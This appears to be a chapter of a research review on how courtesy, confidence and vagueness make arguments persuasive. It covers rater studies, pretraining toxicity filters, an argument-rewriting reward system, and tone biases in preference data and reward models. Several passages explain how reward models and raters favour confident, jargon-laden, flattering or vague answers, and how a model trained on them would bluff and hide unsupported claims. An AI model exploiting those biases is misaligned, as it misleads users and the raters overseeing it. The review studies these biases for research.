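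The analysis controlled for the debaters' and voters' age, party, religion and other characteristics, but not for the quality of the arguments. A debater who takes care to write "I do not agree" may also take more care with the evidence, so the votes could have rewarded better arguments. Votes also record who seemed to win, not who changed a voter's mind, since a voter can choose the more skilful side without changing their opinion.

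ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, has a more direct measure of belief. People post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The rules require posters to explain their reasons in at least 500 characters and to reply promptly to their challengers. If a reply changes their view, they mark it with a delta (Δ) and explain how it did so. Moderators enforce the rules, which also forbid low-effort contributions such as a bare link. The forum describes itself as dedicated to civil discourse.

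For the main analysis in *Winning Arguments*, Tan, Niculae and colleagues (2016) collected more than 18,000 discussions from the forum. To compare wording rather than topic, they paired each successful challenge with an unsuccessful one that answered the same post and used similar vocabulary, giving 3,456 pairs. The successful challenges contained more hedges, such as "it could be the case". Tan and colleagues suggest that a hedge might signal a weaker argument, or might soften the tone and make the argument easier to accept. The result appears to favour the second explanation.

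The successful replies were longer, which complicates the comparison because longer replies contain more of almost everything. When Tan and colleagues cut the longer opening reply in each pair to match the shorter one, the number of hedges no longer differed significantly. They caution that cutting also discards text, so a feature that stops predicting success in this test may still have mattered. With lengths matched, successful replies still used calmer words and more links to outside sources. They also used fewer positive words than unsuccessful ones, which counts against the simple view that friendlier replies are more persuasive.

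Successful replies also had more bold text, italics and bullet points, but only the difference in italics remained after the researchers controlled for length. The best predictor of success was low overlap between the content words in a reply and those in the original post. Tan and colleagues suggest that different content words can be a sign of new information or a new perspective. If so, people who had asked for their views to be challenged were responding at least partly to substance.

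The researchers do not claim that any of these features caused people to change their minds. The forum is also a poor place to learn what rudeness does, because its rules and members already favour civil discussion. A delta shows only that an argument persuaded someone, so a reply that talked someone out of taking their tablets by citing three neighbours would earn one just as a sound reply would.

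### When rudeness persuades

Courtesy can also make a speaker less convincing. *The Dr. House Effect* (Garcia-Marques, Silva and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies in which experts who used impolite language were more persuasive than experts who used polite language. Popan raised a similar possibility about politicians in an interview with Dolan, citing the 2016 American presidential election as a case where mockery and name-calling were central to a winning campaign.

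*Likeability and Expert Persuasion* (Younan and Martire, 2021) reports two studies of expert evidence of the kind that jurors hear, in which people judged dislikeable experts less persuasive. This is compatible with the earlier result, because an expert can be blunt about the evidence without being dislikeable in general. Bluntness may also sound like confidence. Polite speakers often hedge, so a polite expert could seem less sure of the diagnosis, though that is only one possible explanation.

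If readers treat a language model as an expert, as many may when they ask about medicine, courtesy could make its bad advice less persuasive. The courteous version of the tablets argument might then do less harm than a brisk version that says the tablets cause illness and tells the reader to stop taking them. If the model were trained to be confident as well as courteous, its bad advice would not become less persuasive in this way.

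### Confidence and the people who rate model answers

Unlike readers of a political debate, raters of model answers usually have no stake in the answer, and developers often ask them whether it is correct. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether tone affects how well raters judge correctness. They gave five language models hidden instructions to be either cautious and uncertain, as if they did not know the topic, or authoritative, assertive and persuasive. Two other instructions were to use very simple words and to use technical language. The models then summarised news articles, wrote product descriptions and answered how-to questions.

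The experiment used 1,500 answers. One group of crowdworkers scored each answer for overall quality, a second marked any errors, and a third rated how assertive and how complex it was. Since the instructions might also change how many mistakes the models made, the researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. The table gives the percentage of answers in which the crowdworkers and the researchers found a factual error. The last column is the crowdworkers' figure divided by the researchers'.

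| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 0.21 |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% | 0.57 |
| Assertive and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 0.09 |
| Simple words | 5.1% | 25.0% | 0.20 |
| Technical language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 0.24 |

By the researchers' count, the assertive answers contained about twice as many factual errors as the cautious ones, but crowdworkers reported fewer than a third as many errors in the assertive answers as in the cautious ones. The crowdworkers' error rate was more than half the researchers' rate for the cautious answers, but only about a tenth of it for the assertive ones. Confidence pleased the raters, and it was also associated with a failure to notice mistakes, even though they had been instructed to check facts using Wikipedia or Google.

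Technical language did not have this effect. Crowdworkers reported about as many factual errors in the technical answers as in the simple ones, though the technical answers contained fewer. A rater who took technical vocabulary as a sign of accuracy would therefore usually have been right in this experiment. Crowdworkers did under-report repetition in both technical and assertive answers. The researchers found it in 15.2% of the technical answers and 10.5% of the assertive ones, while crowdworkers reported it in 3.2% and 1.2%.

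The crowdworkers' pay may help explain why they missed so many errors. They received £0.60 for checking a pair of answers, and the median pay across the experiments was a little over £13 an hour, which suggests that a typical pair took less than three minutes. Looking up every claim in two answers takes longer than that. A worker in a hurry has to decide which claims look doubtful, and nothing about a confident claim suggests that it needs checking. Hosking and colleagues suggest that developers could reduce the problem by using trained raters with better incentives, or by carefully combining several raters' judgements.

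Another of their experiments suggests that raters' general impression of an answer affects how many errors they think it has. The researchers included some answers that a model had written for a different prompt. Crowdworkers correctly marked these as irrelevant, but also rated them as less factual, even though being off-topic doesn't make a statement false. A good impression may also lead raters to overlook real errors.

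Even an error that a rater notices may lower an answer's score only slightly. In the same experiment, on 900 answers, Hosking and colleagues measured how strongly each kind of error was associated with a lower overall score from a separate group of raters. Refusing a reasonable request had the strongest association. Factual errors and misstatements of the material in the request had much weaker ones. A model trained on such scores would be penalized more for declining to answer than for answering wrongly, which fits DeVilling's account of why models bluff.

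Assertiveness and overall quality scores were also closely correlated, at 0.68 (1 would be a perfect correlation). This probably overstates how much raters value confidence, because the assertiveness question asked how "assertive and persuasive" a response was, and people are likely to call a good answer persuasive whatever its tone. Hosking and colleagues say it is unclear whether assertiveness raises quality scores or the reverse.

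The hidden instructions changed the content of the answers as well as their tone. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, and the cautious instruction raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. The researchers left refusals out of their main analysis and found that including them did not change the conclusions. But the remaining assertive and cautious answers did not differ only in tone, so mistakes in the assertive ones might have been harder to spot for some other reason. The researchers also acknowledge that their checks were not strictly unbiased.

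All five models date from 2023 or earlier and have been replaced by much stronger ones, so the error rates in the table are a poor guide to current systems. The raters' behaviour may have changed less. Better models are likely to make fewer but more plausible mistakes, which could make raters rely on tone even more, unless they also have better tools for checking.

The experiment concerns factual errors, whereas the tablets argument has faulty reasoning. Confidence probably hides bad reasoning at least as well as it hides factual errors, but Hosking and colleagues did not test that. They also did not vary courtesy. Their cautious answers scored lowest on overall quality, so a courteous model that hedges could be rated below a confident one.

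The researchers also compared models to see whether RLHF makes answers more assertive. Answers from Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models' answers of the same rated quality. Answers from Command 52B, a Cohere model trained on preference scores without RLHF, sounded less assertive for their rated quality. The researchers call this comparison preliminary because the two models also differed in other ways. Command's results do show that an answer can get high ratings without sounding especially assertive.

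## Studies of moderated and filtered training text

Readers rate arguments somewhat higher when they are courteous, so it matters how courtesy and reasoning are combined in the text a model learns from. Researchers have begun to measure what developers' filters leave in pretraining text, and a few have trained models on deliberately ruder or politer text.

### What toxicity filters catch

*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveys 55 technical reports on English language models to see how developers keep harmful text out of pretraining. The crudest method is a list of words. The developers of C4, a widely used cleaned copy of part of Common Crawl, used a list from the image company Shutterstock and treated any sentence with a listed word as toxic. Other developers block whole websites or use a classifier, a program trained on labelled examples to score text. Many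 developers reveal little about their filtering. For example, the report on Google's Gemma models says only that the developers used rules and classifiers to remove harmful or low-quality content.

One of the most common classifiers is Perspective, from Google and its sister company Jigsaw. It defines toxic comments as "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comments likely to drive someone away from a discussion". *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (2025) explains that its scores run from 0 to 1 and estimate the share of readers who would see a comment that way, so a score of 0.7 means about seven readers in ten. Stranisci and Hardmeier removed sentences that scored 0.8 or more, a threshold in line with earlier research. "Only a fool still swallows blood-pressure tablets" might score lower than that, since many readers would find it merely brusque. The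 courteous version of the tablets argument would almost certainly pass the filter. Although the definition includes "unreasonable" comments, the score only estimates how readers would react, so it can't establish whether three neighbours are enough evidence about a drug.

Courteous wording can also help openly prejudiced text get past a filter. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) tested commercial moderation services on several kinds of hate speech, including machine-written statements about minority groups from the ToxiGen dataset, where the hatred is often implicit. Positive words such as "lucky", "brave", "health" and "respect" accounted for about 10% of the hateful statements the services failed to flag, and implicit hatred for about 20%. Perspective and Microsoft's service did worst on implicit hatred. The courteous tablets argument contains both "health" and "respect", though the services might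 treat those words differently in a medical argument.

The same services relied too heavily on the names of social groups, so they often flagged harmless text that mentioned one. Such a filter can remove a plain statement by a member of a minority and keep a polite statement that demeans that minority. This supports the complaint that civility rules target the wrong thing, at least for hate speech.

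*ToxiFrench* (2025), a project on detecting toxic French text, names some of the cases that filters find hard. "Deceptive benevolence" is a hateful proposition in a polite, rational or kindly form, and "pseudo-rational manipulation" makes a toxic position look scientifically or logically rigorous. The researchers used these categories to shape the step-by-step reasoning they taught their detector, so developers can at least try to build filters that detect toxic content in polite or rational-sounding text. Even a perfect filter for hatred would keep the tablets argument, however, because that argument attacks no group.

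### Quality filters keep most of what toxicity filters flag

A quality filter compares web pages with text that a developer already considers good. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier on Wikipedia, books and OpenWebText, then removed pages that were too unlike them. OpenWebText consists of pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three upvotes, so the filter reflects the tastes of Reddit voters as well as those of encyclopedia editors. It may favour careful, well-mannered prose and remove abuse along with the junk.

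Stranisci and Hardmeier tested this on five samples of Common Crawl from August 2024, each with about 103,000 documents. They built one quality filter from Wikipedia and another from OpenWebText, training each on 50,000 good documents and 50,000 random web pages. They also used two word lists and three toxicity classifiers to flag harmful sentences, and checked how many of those sentences would pass the quality filters. All the text they analysed mentioned at least one identifiable person.

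The Wikipedia filter kept 85% of all sentences and 90.5% of the flagged ones (the figure in the paper's table; its text has 93.5%). The OpenWebText filter kept 55% of all sentences and 69.3% of the flagged ones. Both filters therefore slightly raised the proportion of flagged text. If 2% of sentences were flagged at the start, the Wikipedia filter would raise that to about 2.1% and the OpenWebText filter to about 2.5%.

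Flagged sentences are not always harmful, or even rude. The phrase "married to" was among the five most frequent matches for one of the word lists, and "sex" was among the top five for the other. The toxicity classifiers also disagreed with each other, so a developer who switches classifiers changes which sentences count as harmful. A program called profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences flagged by the classifier used for the Dolma collection.

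These results weaken one version of the suspicion about polite training text, in which filters remove nearly all rude writing, like the imaginary forum's moderator who deleted every uncivil post. All three toxicity classifiers removed less than 1% of the mentions of people, partly because most web pages aren't abusive, and the quality filters did not compensate. The forum example may still describe particular well-moderated sites, whose deleted posts never reach the crawl. Stranisci and Hardmeier did not count courteous bad arguments, so the size of that problem is unknown.

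### Why some abuse in pretraining can help

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, found that leaving some abuse in the training text can work better than removing it all when a developer wants a model that doesn't write abuse. They trained a series of small models, each with a billion parameters (adjustable numbers), on a fixed amount of C4 plus a varying amount of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The share of 4chan text rose from 0% to 25% in steps of five points. They trained each version twice, then asked it to continue thousands of prompts, many designed to draw out toxic text. Perspective scored the continuations for toxicity.

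Without any correction, the models wrote more toxic text as the share of 4chan posts in their training data rose to 20%. To reduce the toxicity, Li and colleagues tried a prompt that asked for respectful output, and steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from a pattern associated with toxicity while it writes. They also tried supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on preference data without a separate reward model. The table gives average toxicity on the ToxiGen prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100.

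| Correction | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respect | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |

Before any correction, the model trained partly on 4chan text was more toxic than the model trained only on C4, but it was less toxic after every correction. The gain was small with supervised fine-tuning and large with weak steering, which had little effect on the model's ability to predict ordinary text. Strong steering lowered toxicity to 2.6 but clearly reduced that ability. When 4chan made up more than about 10% of the training text, toxicity after steering began to rise again, although it stayed below that of the C4-only model.

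Li and colleagues explain the result by how models store concepts. A model has to represent more concepts than it has internal dimensions, so some concepts share directions, an overlap the paper calls entanglement. In a toy model with four dimensions, a pattern that was rare in the training data overlapped heavily with other patterns, and the overlap shrank as the pattern became more common. If toxicity is rare in the training text, pushing a model away from it may also push the model away from harmless concepts that share its direction. Simple classifiers detected toxicity from the billion-parameter models' internal activity slightly more accurately when the training text included 4chan, which fits this explanation.

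Li and colleagues used Perspective to score continuations of ToxiGen prompts, where implicit hatred is common, but *Lost in Moderation* found Perspective among the worst services at detecting implicit hatred. If a correction taught a model to express the same prejudice politely, its Perspective score could improve. The experiment shows that the models wrote less text that Perspective rates as toxic, but not that they stopped making the harmful claims.

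The finding might extend to courteous bad arguments, but this is conjecture. A model trained on both rude and courteous versions of the tablets argument might learn to represent the argument's tone separately from its reasoning, and a developer could then correct the reasoning without changing the tone. However, a civility filter makes rudeness rare while leaving plenty of bad reasoning in the text. If rarity causes entanglement, a model trained on a civil forum should have trouble representing rudeness but no special trouble representing unsound arguments. No one has tested this by training models on different mixtures of courteous and rude bad arguments.

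O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Deep Ignorance* that training on bad data may help only with some problems. They removed text related to biological threats from pretraining and found that the models lacked that knowledge and were hard to teach it later. They speculate that exposure to bad examples helps developers control general tendencies, such as toxicity, while filtering works better for precise knowledge found in few documents. Presenting weak claims persuasively looks more like a general tendency, because it needs no rare facts. If so, filtering out bad arguments might do little to prevent it, though O'Brien and colleagues did not study arguments.

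Filtering may become less common. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, trained models on samples of Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of the same text. With enough training, the larger models predicted held-out text better when nothing had been removed. They estimate that, for a full 240-trillion-token crawl, training on unfiltered text would give better results at about 10^30 calculations, roughly 2,000 times their figure for the largest current training runs. Until then, filtering still helps. If developers eventually stop filtering, any effect of their filters on politeness should disappear, but the effect of forum moderators would remain.

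Mohri and colleagues do expect one kind of text to harm a large model: false content that looks just like high-quality writing. They briefly checked how common it is by having a model compare web documents with exam questions and answers. In medical genetics, an average of 2.8 documents supported the correct answer to each question and 0.23 contradicted it, while 14.3 were related but did neither. These figures are reassuring about textbook facts but less informative about arguments. The model would probably class a polished account of the three neighbours, for example, as merely related.

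### Fine-tuning on a civil forum and an uncivil one

In *Incivility and Rigidity*, Churina and Jaidka (2024) tested whether a model picks up the manners of a forum by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, on two collections of political posts. One came from ChangeMyView, the Reddit forum whose rules favour civil discussion, and the other from Twitter replies to members of the US Congress. The researchers then asked the models to write political posts from lists of keywords and scored the results with Perspective, which estimates, among other things, how likely readers are to find a text respectful, compassionate or curious.

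The models reproduced some of the difference in manners. The model trained on Reddit posts averaged 0.52 for respect and 0.53 for compassion, and the one trained on Twitter posts averaged 0.35 and 0.26. But the Reddit model scored lower than the Reddit users whose posts it was trained on, who averaged 0.58 and 0.61. Churina and Jaidka also report a large rise in toxicity, with an effect size of 0.8, but the averages in their table (0.18 for the users and 0.21 for the model) and the spreads give an effect size of about 0.2. Toxicity was much lower, at 0.06, when the original model was shown a few Reddit posts in the prompt.

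These scores measure tone, not soundness, so the courteous tablets argument would very likely score higher than the rude one on respect and compassion. A high curiosity score can also come from the instructions, since the researchers asked the models to invite replies, partly by asking questions. Churina and Jaidka also looked for appeals to outside sources, which would be some evidence of support, but the paper's tables conflict. One gives the Reddit model 11 such appeals and the Twitter model one, while another gives them 2 and 11. Neither count shows whether the sources supported the claims.

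The forum data help test the assumption that moderated text is both civil and well argued. Among posts that gave a justification, annotators marked 22% of the Reddit posts and 21% of the Twitter posts as uncivil, under a broad definition that includes exaggeration. Among posts that invited a response, they marked 29% on Reddit and 44% on Twitter as uncivil. Only 30% of the Reddit posts gave a justification, compared with 64% of the Twitter posts, though how the posts were selected may explain part of that gap. Personal experience counted as justification, so an anecdote could qualify.

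Asking for politeness in the prompt barely changed the scores. With data from both platforms and no examples in the prompt, the respect score rose from 0.544 to 0.550. Churina and Jaidka also describe some of the polite responses as long but insubstantial. One began "Let's start a conversation and share ideas" and discussed accountable government, then ended with hashtags that called a politician a crook and urged people to vote her out. It gave no support for the accusation. This is a single example from an old model, but it shows that a request for politeness can make the opening of a post courteous without changing its claim.

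The results in Churina and Jaidka's *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Noisy Data for Political Argument Generation* (2024), the earlier version of this study, may be unreliable. It reported that models fine-tuned on Reddit data scored highest on discussion quality, which the later version contradicts. The earlier version's main table also repeats values across conditions. For the combined data, for example, respect is 0.218 and compassion 0.292 whether the model saw no examples, saw a few or had been fine-tuned. Several of the table's values for the model match the later version's values for human posts, which suggests that the researchers had mixed up the two.

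### Rewriting bad arguments to make them appropriate

The studies so far concern models that might learn to launder by accident. One research project comes closer to doing it by design, though for a different purpose. It began with a definition of inappropriate language. Ziegenbein, Lange and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling Appropriate Language in Argumentation*, drew up a taxonomy with 14 labels, consisting of "inappropriate" itself, four broad reasons and nine narrower ones:

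- **Toxic emotions:** excessive intensity, or emotional deception such as personal attacks, threats and appeals to pity or popularity.
- **Missing commitment:** a lack of seriousness, or an unwillingness to consider opposing arguments.
- **Missing intelligibility:** unclear meaning, irrelevance, or confusing reasoning in which claims and premises seem unconnected.
- **Other reasons:** serious spelling and grammar mistakes, or anything else.

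Three annotators labeled each of 2,191 arguments from debates, question-and-answer forums and reviews, and 1,182 were classed as inappropriate in the final labels. The taxonomy covers much more than rudeness, and some of its labels concern reasoning, but Ziegenbein and colleagues left out logical fallacies because they considered them too technical. The label for confusing reasoning applied to only 174 arguments, and annotators agreed on it poorly, with a score of 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

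The taxonomy does not cover whether an argument's conclusion follows from its evidence. In one example that the paper presents as appropriate, the writer cites unnamed scientific evidence that children do best with a mother and a father, and continues, "So a lousy father is better than none". The conclusion does not follow, because evidence about two-parent families in general is weak support for a claim about families with a bad father. The argument still counts as appropriate because it is calm, clear and on topic.

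In an earlier set of 304 arguments, however, ratings of appropriateness had a correlation of 0.54 with ratings of how acceptable an argument's premises were. This supports the view that manners carry some information about substance, although annotators who liked an argument's style may also have rated its premises more generously.

Ziegenbein, Skitalinskaya and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Rewriting of Inappropriate Argumentation using Reinforcement Learning from Machine Feedback*, then built a system to repair such arguments. They started with a version of Meta's LLaMA that could follow instructions, and trained it to earn a reward from two programs. One program measures how similar the rewrite's meaning is to that of the original. The other, trained on the annotated arguments, estimates whether the rewrite is appropriate:

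> reward = α × similarity + (1 − α) × appropriateness

The weight α sets how much similarity counts. Another penalty limits how far the model moves from its starting point. The researchers trained four versions with different weights and tested them on 225 inappropriate arguments, alongside rewrites by five people. Readers rated each rewrite from 1 to 5 for appropriateness, keeping the original meaning, and fluency. In a separate study, readers compared rewrites in pairs, which gave each version an average rank from 1 (best) to 6.

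| Who or what rewrote the argument | Appropriate | Same meaning | Fluent | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.22 | 4.17 | 3.40 | 4.32 |
| Trained for appropriateness only | 3.77 | 2.65 | 4.16 | 1.89 |
| Appropriateness weighted more | 3.50 | 2.96 | 3.77 | 2.43 |
| Equal weights | 3.15 | 3.38 | 3.34 | 4.01 |
| Similarity weighted more | 2.70 | 4.75 | 2.89 | 5.15 |
| People | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3.82 | 3.18 |

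Readers preferred the version trained only for appropriateness, even to the human rewrites, although it changed the meaning most. It was also the most fluent, which may have helped. The equal-weights version shows that a reward can improve when the judgement it stands for does not. Training raised the share of its rewrites that the classifier labelled acceptable from 62% to 83%, but readers found them slightly less appropriate than the starting model's.

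Neither part of the reward measures whether an argument is sound. With α at 0.5 and invented scores, a rewrite of the rude tablets argument that removes the insult and keeps the three neighbours might score 0.8 for similarity and 0.9 for appropriateness, for a reward of 0.85. A rewrite that also admits that three people feeling better proves nothing about the tablets would be just as appropriate, but it departs further from the original, so its similarity might be 0.5 and its reward 0.70. Training would favour the first rewrite, which keeps the fallacy. The appropriateness classifier might give visibly confused reasoning a lower score, but a fallacy in clear prose would do little to lower it.

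The paper's leading example follows this pattern. In a debate about abortion, a commenter asks people who bring up rape whether they would cut off an arm broken in a fight because it reminded them of the fight, then says that anyone who would needs a psychiatrist. The version that weighted appropriateness more removed the shouting and the insult, asked the same question politely and added "Of course, the answer is no". The analogy assumes that continuing a pregnancy is like keeping an arm that will heal, which the other side disputes. The rewrite doesn't justify that assumption, but it now sounds as if a reasonable person wrote it.

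Without any reward for similarity, the system can drop a bad argument. The version trained only for appropriateness replaced the arm analogy with a remark about the value of therapy, which removed both the fallacy and the commenter's point. Its output can also be inaccurate. Another commenter, who wanted George W. Bush and Tony Blair tried for war crimes, wrote that Hitler invaded Poland in 1932 (the invasion took place in 1939). The same version kept the wrong date in a smoother sentence and added that justice had been served on "the German and British leaders", which turned a demand to try Blair into a claim that a British leader had already faced justice.

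The study did not measure whether readers believed the rewrites more than the originals, so it can't show whether the system makes bad arguments look sound. Popan and colleagues' experiments suggest that removing an insult would make an argument seem more rational. Researchers could test this directly by showing some readers the original and others the rewrite, then asking both groups how strongly the argument supports its conclusion.

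Ziegenbein and colleagues built the system to let more people take part in discussion. Moderators can't keep up with the volume of abusive posts, and reading them causes psychological harm. A platform that is unsure about a post may delete it, which silences the writer. A rewrite could keep the writer's view in the discussion and spare readers the abuse. Someone who argues badly when angry may also have a point worth hearing, and others can answer a calm version of a bad analogy more easily than a string of insults. The researchers say the system isn't ready for real use, partly because they did not study invented content. They also consider it ethically doubtful to change people's words without consent.

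## Measurements of tone in preference data and reward models

Ziegenbein and colleagues wrote the reward formula for their rewriting system, so they knew what it rewarded. Developers who train a chat model on people's preferences usually don't know what they are rewarding, because any reward for tone is hidden in the reward model. Researchers have looked for this reward both in people's choices and in the scores that trained reward models give.

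### What raters choose when answers differ in tone

In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) took pairs of answers that people had already compared and used an AI model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label each pair for 40 traits. For a trait such as politeness, the model picked the answer that showed more of it, or marked both or neither. The researchers then counted how often people had preferred the answer with more of the trait.

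They combine two quantities into a measure called strength:

> strength = κ × relevance

Relevance is the share of pairs in which the labeller judged that one answer had more of the trait than the other. Cohen's kappa (κ) measures how far those judgements agree with people's preferences beyond chance. Chance agreement here is 50%, so κ is twice the rate of agreement minus one. It is 1 if people always preferred the answer with more of the trait, 0 if they preferred it half the time, and −1 if they never did. Suppose one answer is more polite in 60 pairs out of 100, and people prefer the polite one in 45 of those 60. Agreement is 75%, so κ is 0.5. Relevance is 0.6, and strength, the product of the two, is 0.3.

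The researchers applied this to three datasets. Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. The sample contained 10,000 English conversations from the summer of 2024. PRISM has about 8,000 conversations and focuses on controversial and value-laden subjects. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers. Two experts, two non-experts and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo judged each pair, and the people varied across the dataset. The table gives strength for people's choices. The percentages, calculated from κ, show how often people preferred the answer with more of the trait when the labeller saw a difference.

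| Trait | Chatbot Arena | PRISM | MultiPref |
|---|---|---|---|
| More structured formatting | 0.17 (62%) | 0.09 (73%) | 0.23 (75%) |
| More verbose | 0.16 (58%) | 0.26 (64%) | 0.34 (68%) |
| More factually correct | 0.11 (68%) | 0.13 (76%) | 0.07 (76%) |
| More confident | 0.10 (62%) | 0.10 (61%) | 0.06 (65%) |
| More polite | 0.01 (51%) | 0.15 (63%) | 0.14 (71%) |
| Admits limits or uncertainty more | −0.05 (41%) | −0.01 (48%) | 0.01 (53%) |

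In the Arena data, structure and length rank above factual correctness in strength. When the labeller saw a difference in correctness, voters chose the more correct answer 68% of the time, a higher rate than for structure, so the ranking doesn't show that voters cared more about layout than truth. Structure ranks higher because the labeller saw a difference in structure in 71% of pairs and a difference in correctness in 30%. A reward model trained on these votes would still have more than twice as many pairs from which to learn a preference for structure as for correctness.

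Preferences in all three datasets also favored confident answers. Arena voters preferred the more confident answer 62% of the time, and the answer that admitted more uncertainty only 41% of the time. Training a model on their votes would therefore discourage caveats such as "but three people are too few to tell", both because they make an answer sound less confident and because they admit uncertainty.

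The preference for courtesy is less consistent across datasets. PRISM participants preferred the more polite answer 63% of the time and MultiPref raters 71%, while Arena voters were close to indifferent. PRISM participants also favoured formal language and marked down casual language. Topic may explain part of the difference, since people may want more courtesy when discussing religion or abortion than when asking for help with a spreadsheet, but it can't explain all of it, because MultiPref does not focus on sensitive subjects. The PRISM result is still more worrying than the MultiPref one if politeness can make bad arguments look sound, because value-laden conversations contain many arguments that a rater can't easily check.

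In the MultiPref data, GPT-4 Turbo's choices favored surface traits most, followed by those of non-experts and then experts. For verbosity, strength was 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo, 0.37 in both non-expert samples, and 0.30 and 0.32 in the two expert samples. Structured formatting and formal language followed the same order. The gaps are small but probably real, since two samples from the same group never differed by more than 0.02. Findeis and colleagues suggest that non-experts may follow simpler rules than experts, and AI judges simpler rules still. If so, a developer who replaces experts with crowdworkers, or crowdworkers with a model, to save money gets preference data that favor surface traits more.

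Agreement with users' mistakes was rare, and raters differed on whether they preferred it. In about 5% of Arena pairs, one answer went along with a factual error more than the other did, and voters chose that answer about 65% of the time. MultiPref raters chose such answers about 32% of the time. This may be because Arena voters judged replies to their own questions while MultiPref raters judged replies to other people's, and agreement may please only the person agreed with. But PRISM participants also judged replies to their own questions, and they slightly favoured the answer that did not go along with the error.

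### How far the labels can be trusted

These figures are all correlations. The labeller tended to rate longer answers as better structured, more confident and more correct, so voters who wanted only one of these traits would appear to want them all. For example, a polite answer might win because it is also fuller.

The labels are also imperfect, especially for factual correctness. Two of the researchers labelled 101 Arena pairs by hand without seeing Gemini's choices. Where both the researchers and Gemini marked a difference in politeness, they picked the same answer 87% of the time. For factual correctness, they agreed only 64% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. "More factually correct" in the table may therefore partly mean "looks more correct to Gemini". If structure and confidence influenced Gemini's labels, the data would make tone and accuracy seem more closely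 linked than they are.

Politeness was hard to label in another way. The two researchers agreed on whether it was relevant to a pair only slightly more often than chance would predict (κ = 0.09). In a separate comparison of released models, the researchers had Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 repeat the labelling done by Gemini 2.5 Flash. On the same answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash rated Gemini 2.5 Pro more polite than GPT-4o (+0.47), while Claude rated it less polite (−0.22). The two labellers may have applied different conventions, such as formality and friendliness. Either way, the politeness figures are among the least certain in the table.

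### Changing one feature at a time

Counterfactual pairs separate the effects of traits that occur together. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) made such pairs for length, structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They did not include courtesy, though their flattering answers come close to it.

The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each answer to add a feature such as jargon, then rewrite its own version to remove that feature. A model that rewrites a text also changes other things, such as the rhythm of the sentences, and a reward model might respond to those. The researchers therefore compared the two rewrites with each other and left out the original. For example, GPT-4o might turn "all three feel better" into "all three report symptomatic improvement" and then into "all three say that they feel better". The test would compare the last two.

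The researchers made 100 pairs for each feature. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers used the majority's choice. Four public reward models, all trained on the Skywork preference data, scored the same answers, and three commercial chatbots acted as judges. Skew is the share of pairs in which a model chooses the version with more of the feature. Miscalibration is the share in which the model's choice conflicts with the human majority. A model can have the same skew as people and still be miscalibrated. For example, if people and a reward model each choose the jargon version in 40 of 100 pairs, their skews are equal, but they may have chosen it in different pairs.

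On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs, compared with about 50% expected by chance. For jargon and vagueness, the rate was above 50%, slightly worse than chance. The models chose the jargon version in 47.5% of pairs, while people chose it in 20.9%. The models chose the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, compared with 33.7% for people.

The reward models chose the structured version almost nine times in ten, but people liked it about as much, and miscalibration was lowest for this feature. Readers welcomed lists but mostly rejected needless jargon, which fits Hosking and colleagues' finding that technical language did not make crowdworkers overlook factual errors. Rewarding lists therefore matches people's preferences, at least for the short questions in this test, but rewarding jargon does not.

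The reward models chose the flattering version about as often as people did, which was about 50% of the time, while the chatbots chose it roughly 75–85% of the time. Replacing human judges with chatbots could therefore introduce a bias toward flattery that people do not show.

Some of the conflict between reward models and human majorities probably comes from disagreement among the raters. After dropping ties and three-way splits, the researchers gave each pair an agreement score of 1 if all three raters agreed and two-thirds if only two did. The average for length was 71.9%, where the lowest possible average is 66.7%, so the raters were unanimous on only about one pair in six. No reward model could reliably predict a majority that might have gone the other way with different raters. The raters agreed more often on jargon and structure.

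### How reward models come to favour these features

The researchers then looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 pairs from the Skywork data. When only one answer in a pair was structured as a list, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time.

They also calculated the correlation between each feature and the choices on the rewritten pairs. The average was +0.36 for the reward models, which clearly favoured the features, and −0.12 for people, who leaned slightly against them.

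In ordinary preference data, answers with more jargon win 54.4% of the time, perhaps because they also come from better-informed sources. When the researchers isolated the jargon, most people rejected it, but the reward models often still scored answers higher for it. This fits Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's account of features that occur together, but it does not prove that the imbalance in the data caused the reward models' preference. The imbalance is small, and the language models from which developers build reward models might already have linked jargon with quality.

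### Why vagueness matters most for bad arguments

Flattery and lists leave an argument's claims on the page, where a careful rater can still test them. Vagueness takes them away. A vague version of the tablets argument might read:

> People's experiences of blood-pressure treatment vary widely. Whether continuing is right for someone can depend on side effects, lifestyle and overall wellbeing.

Nobody can check a vague answer about whether to stop taking tablets, and it contains no step from evidence to conclusion that a reader could fault. A reader already tempted to stop could still take it as permission. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that raters penalize vague statements less because they are harder to prove false. A reward model trained on those ratings would favour answers that hide whether an argument has any support.

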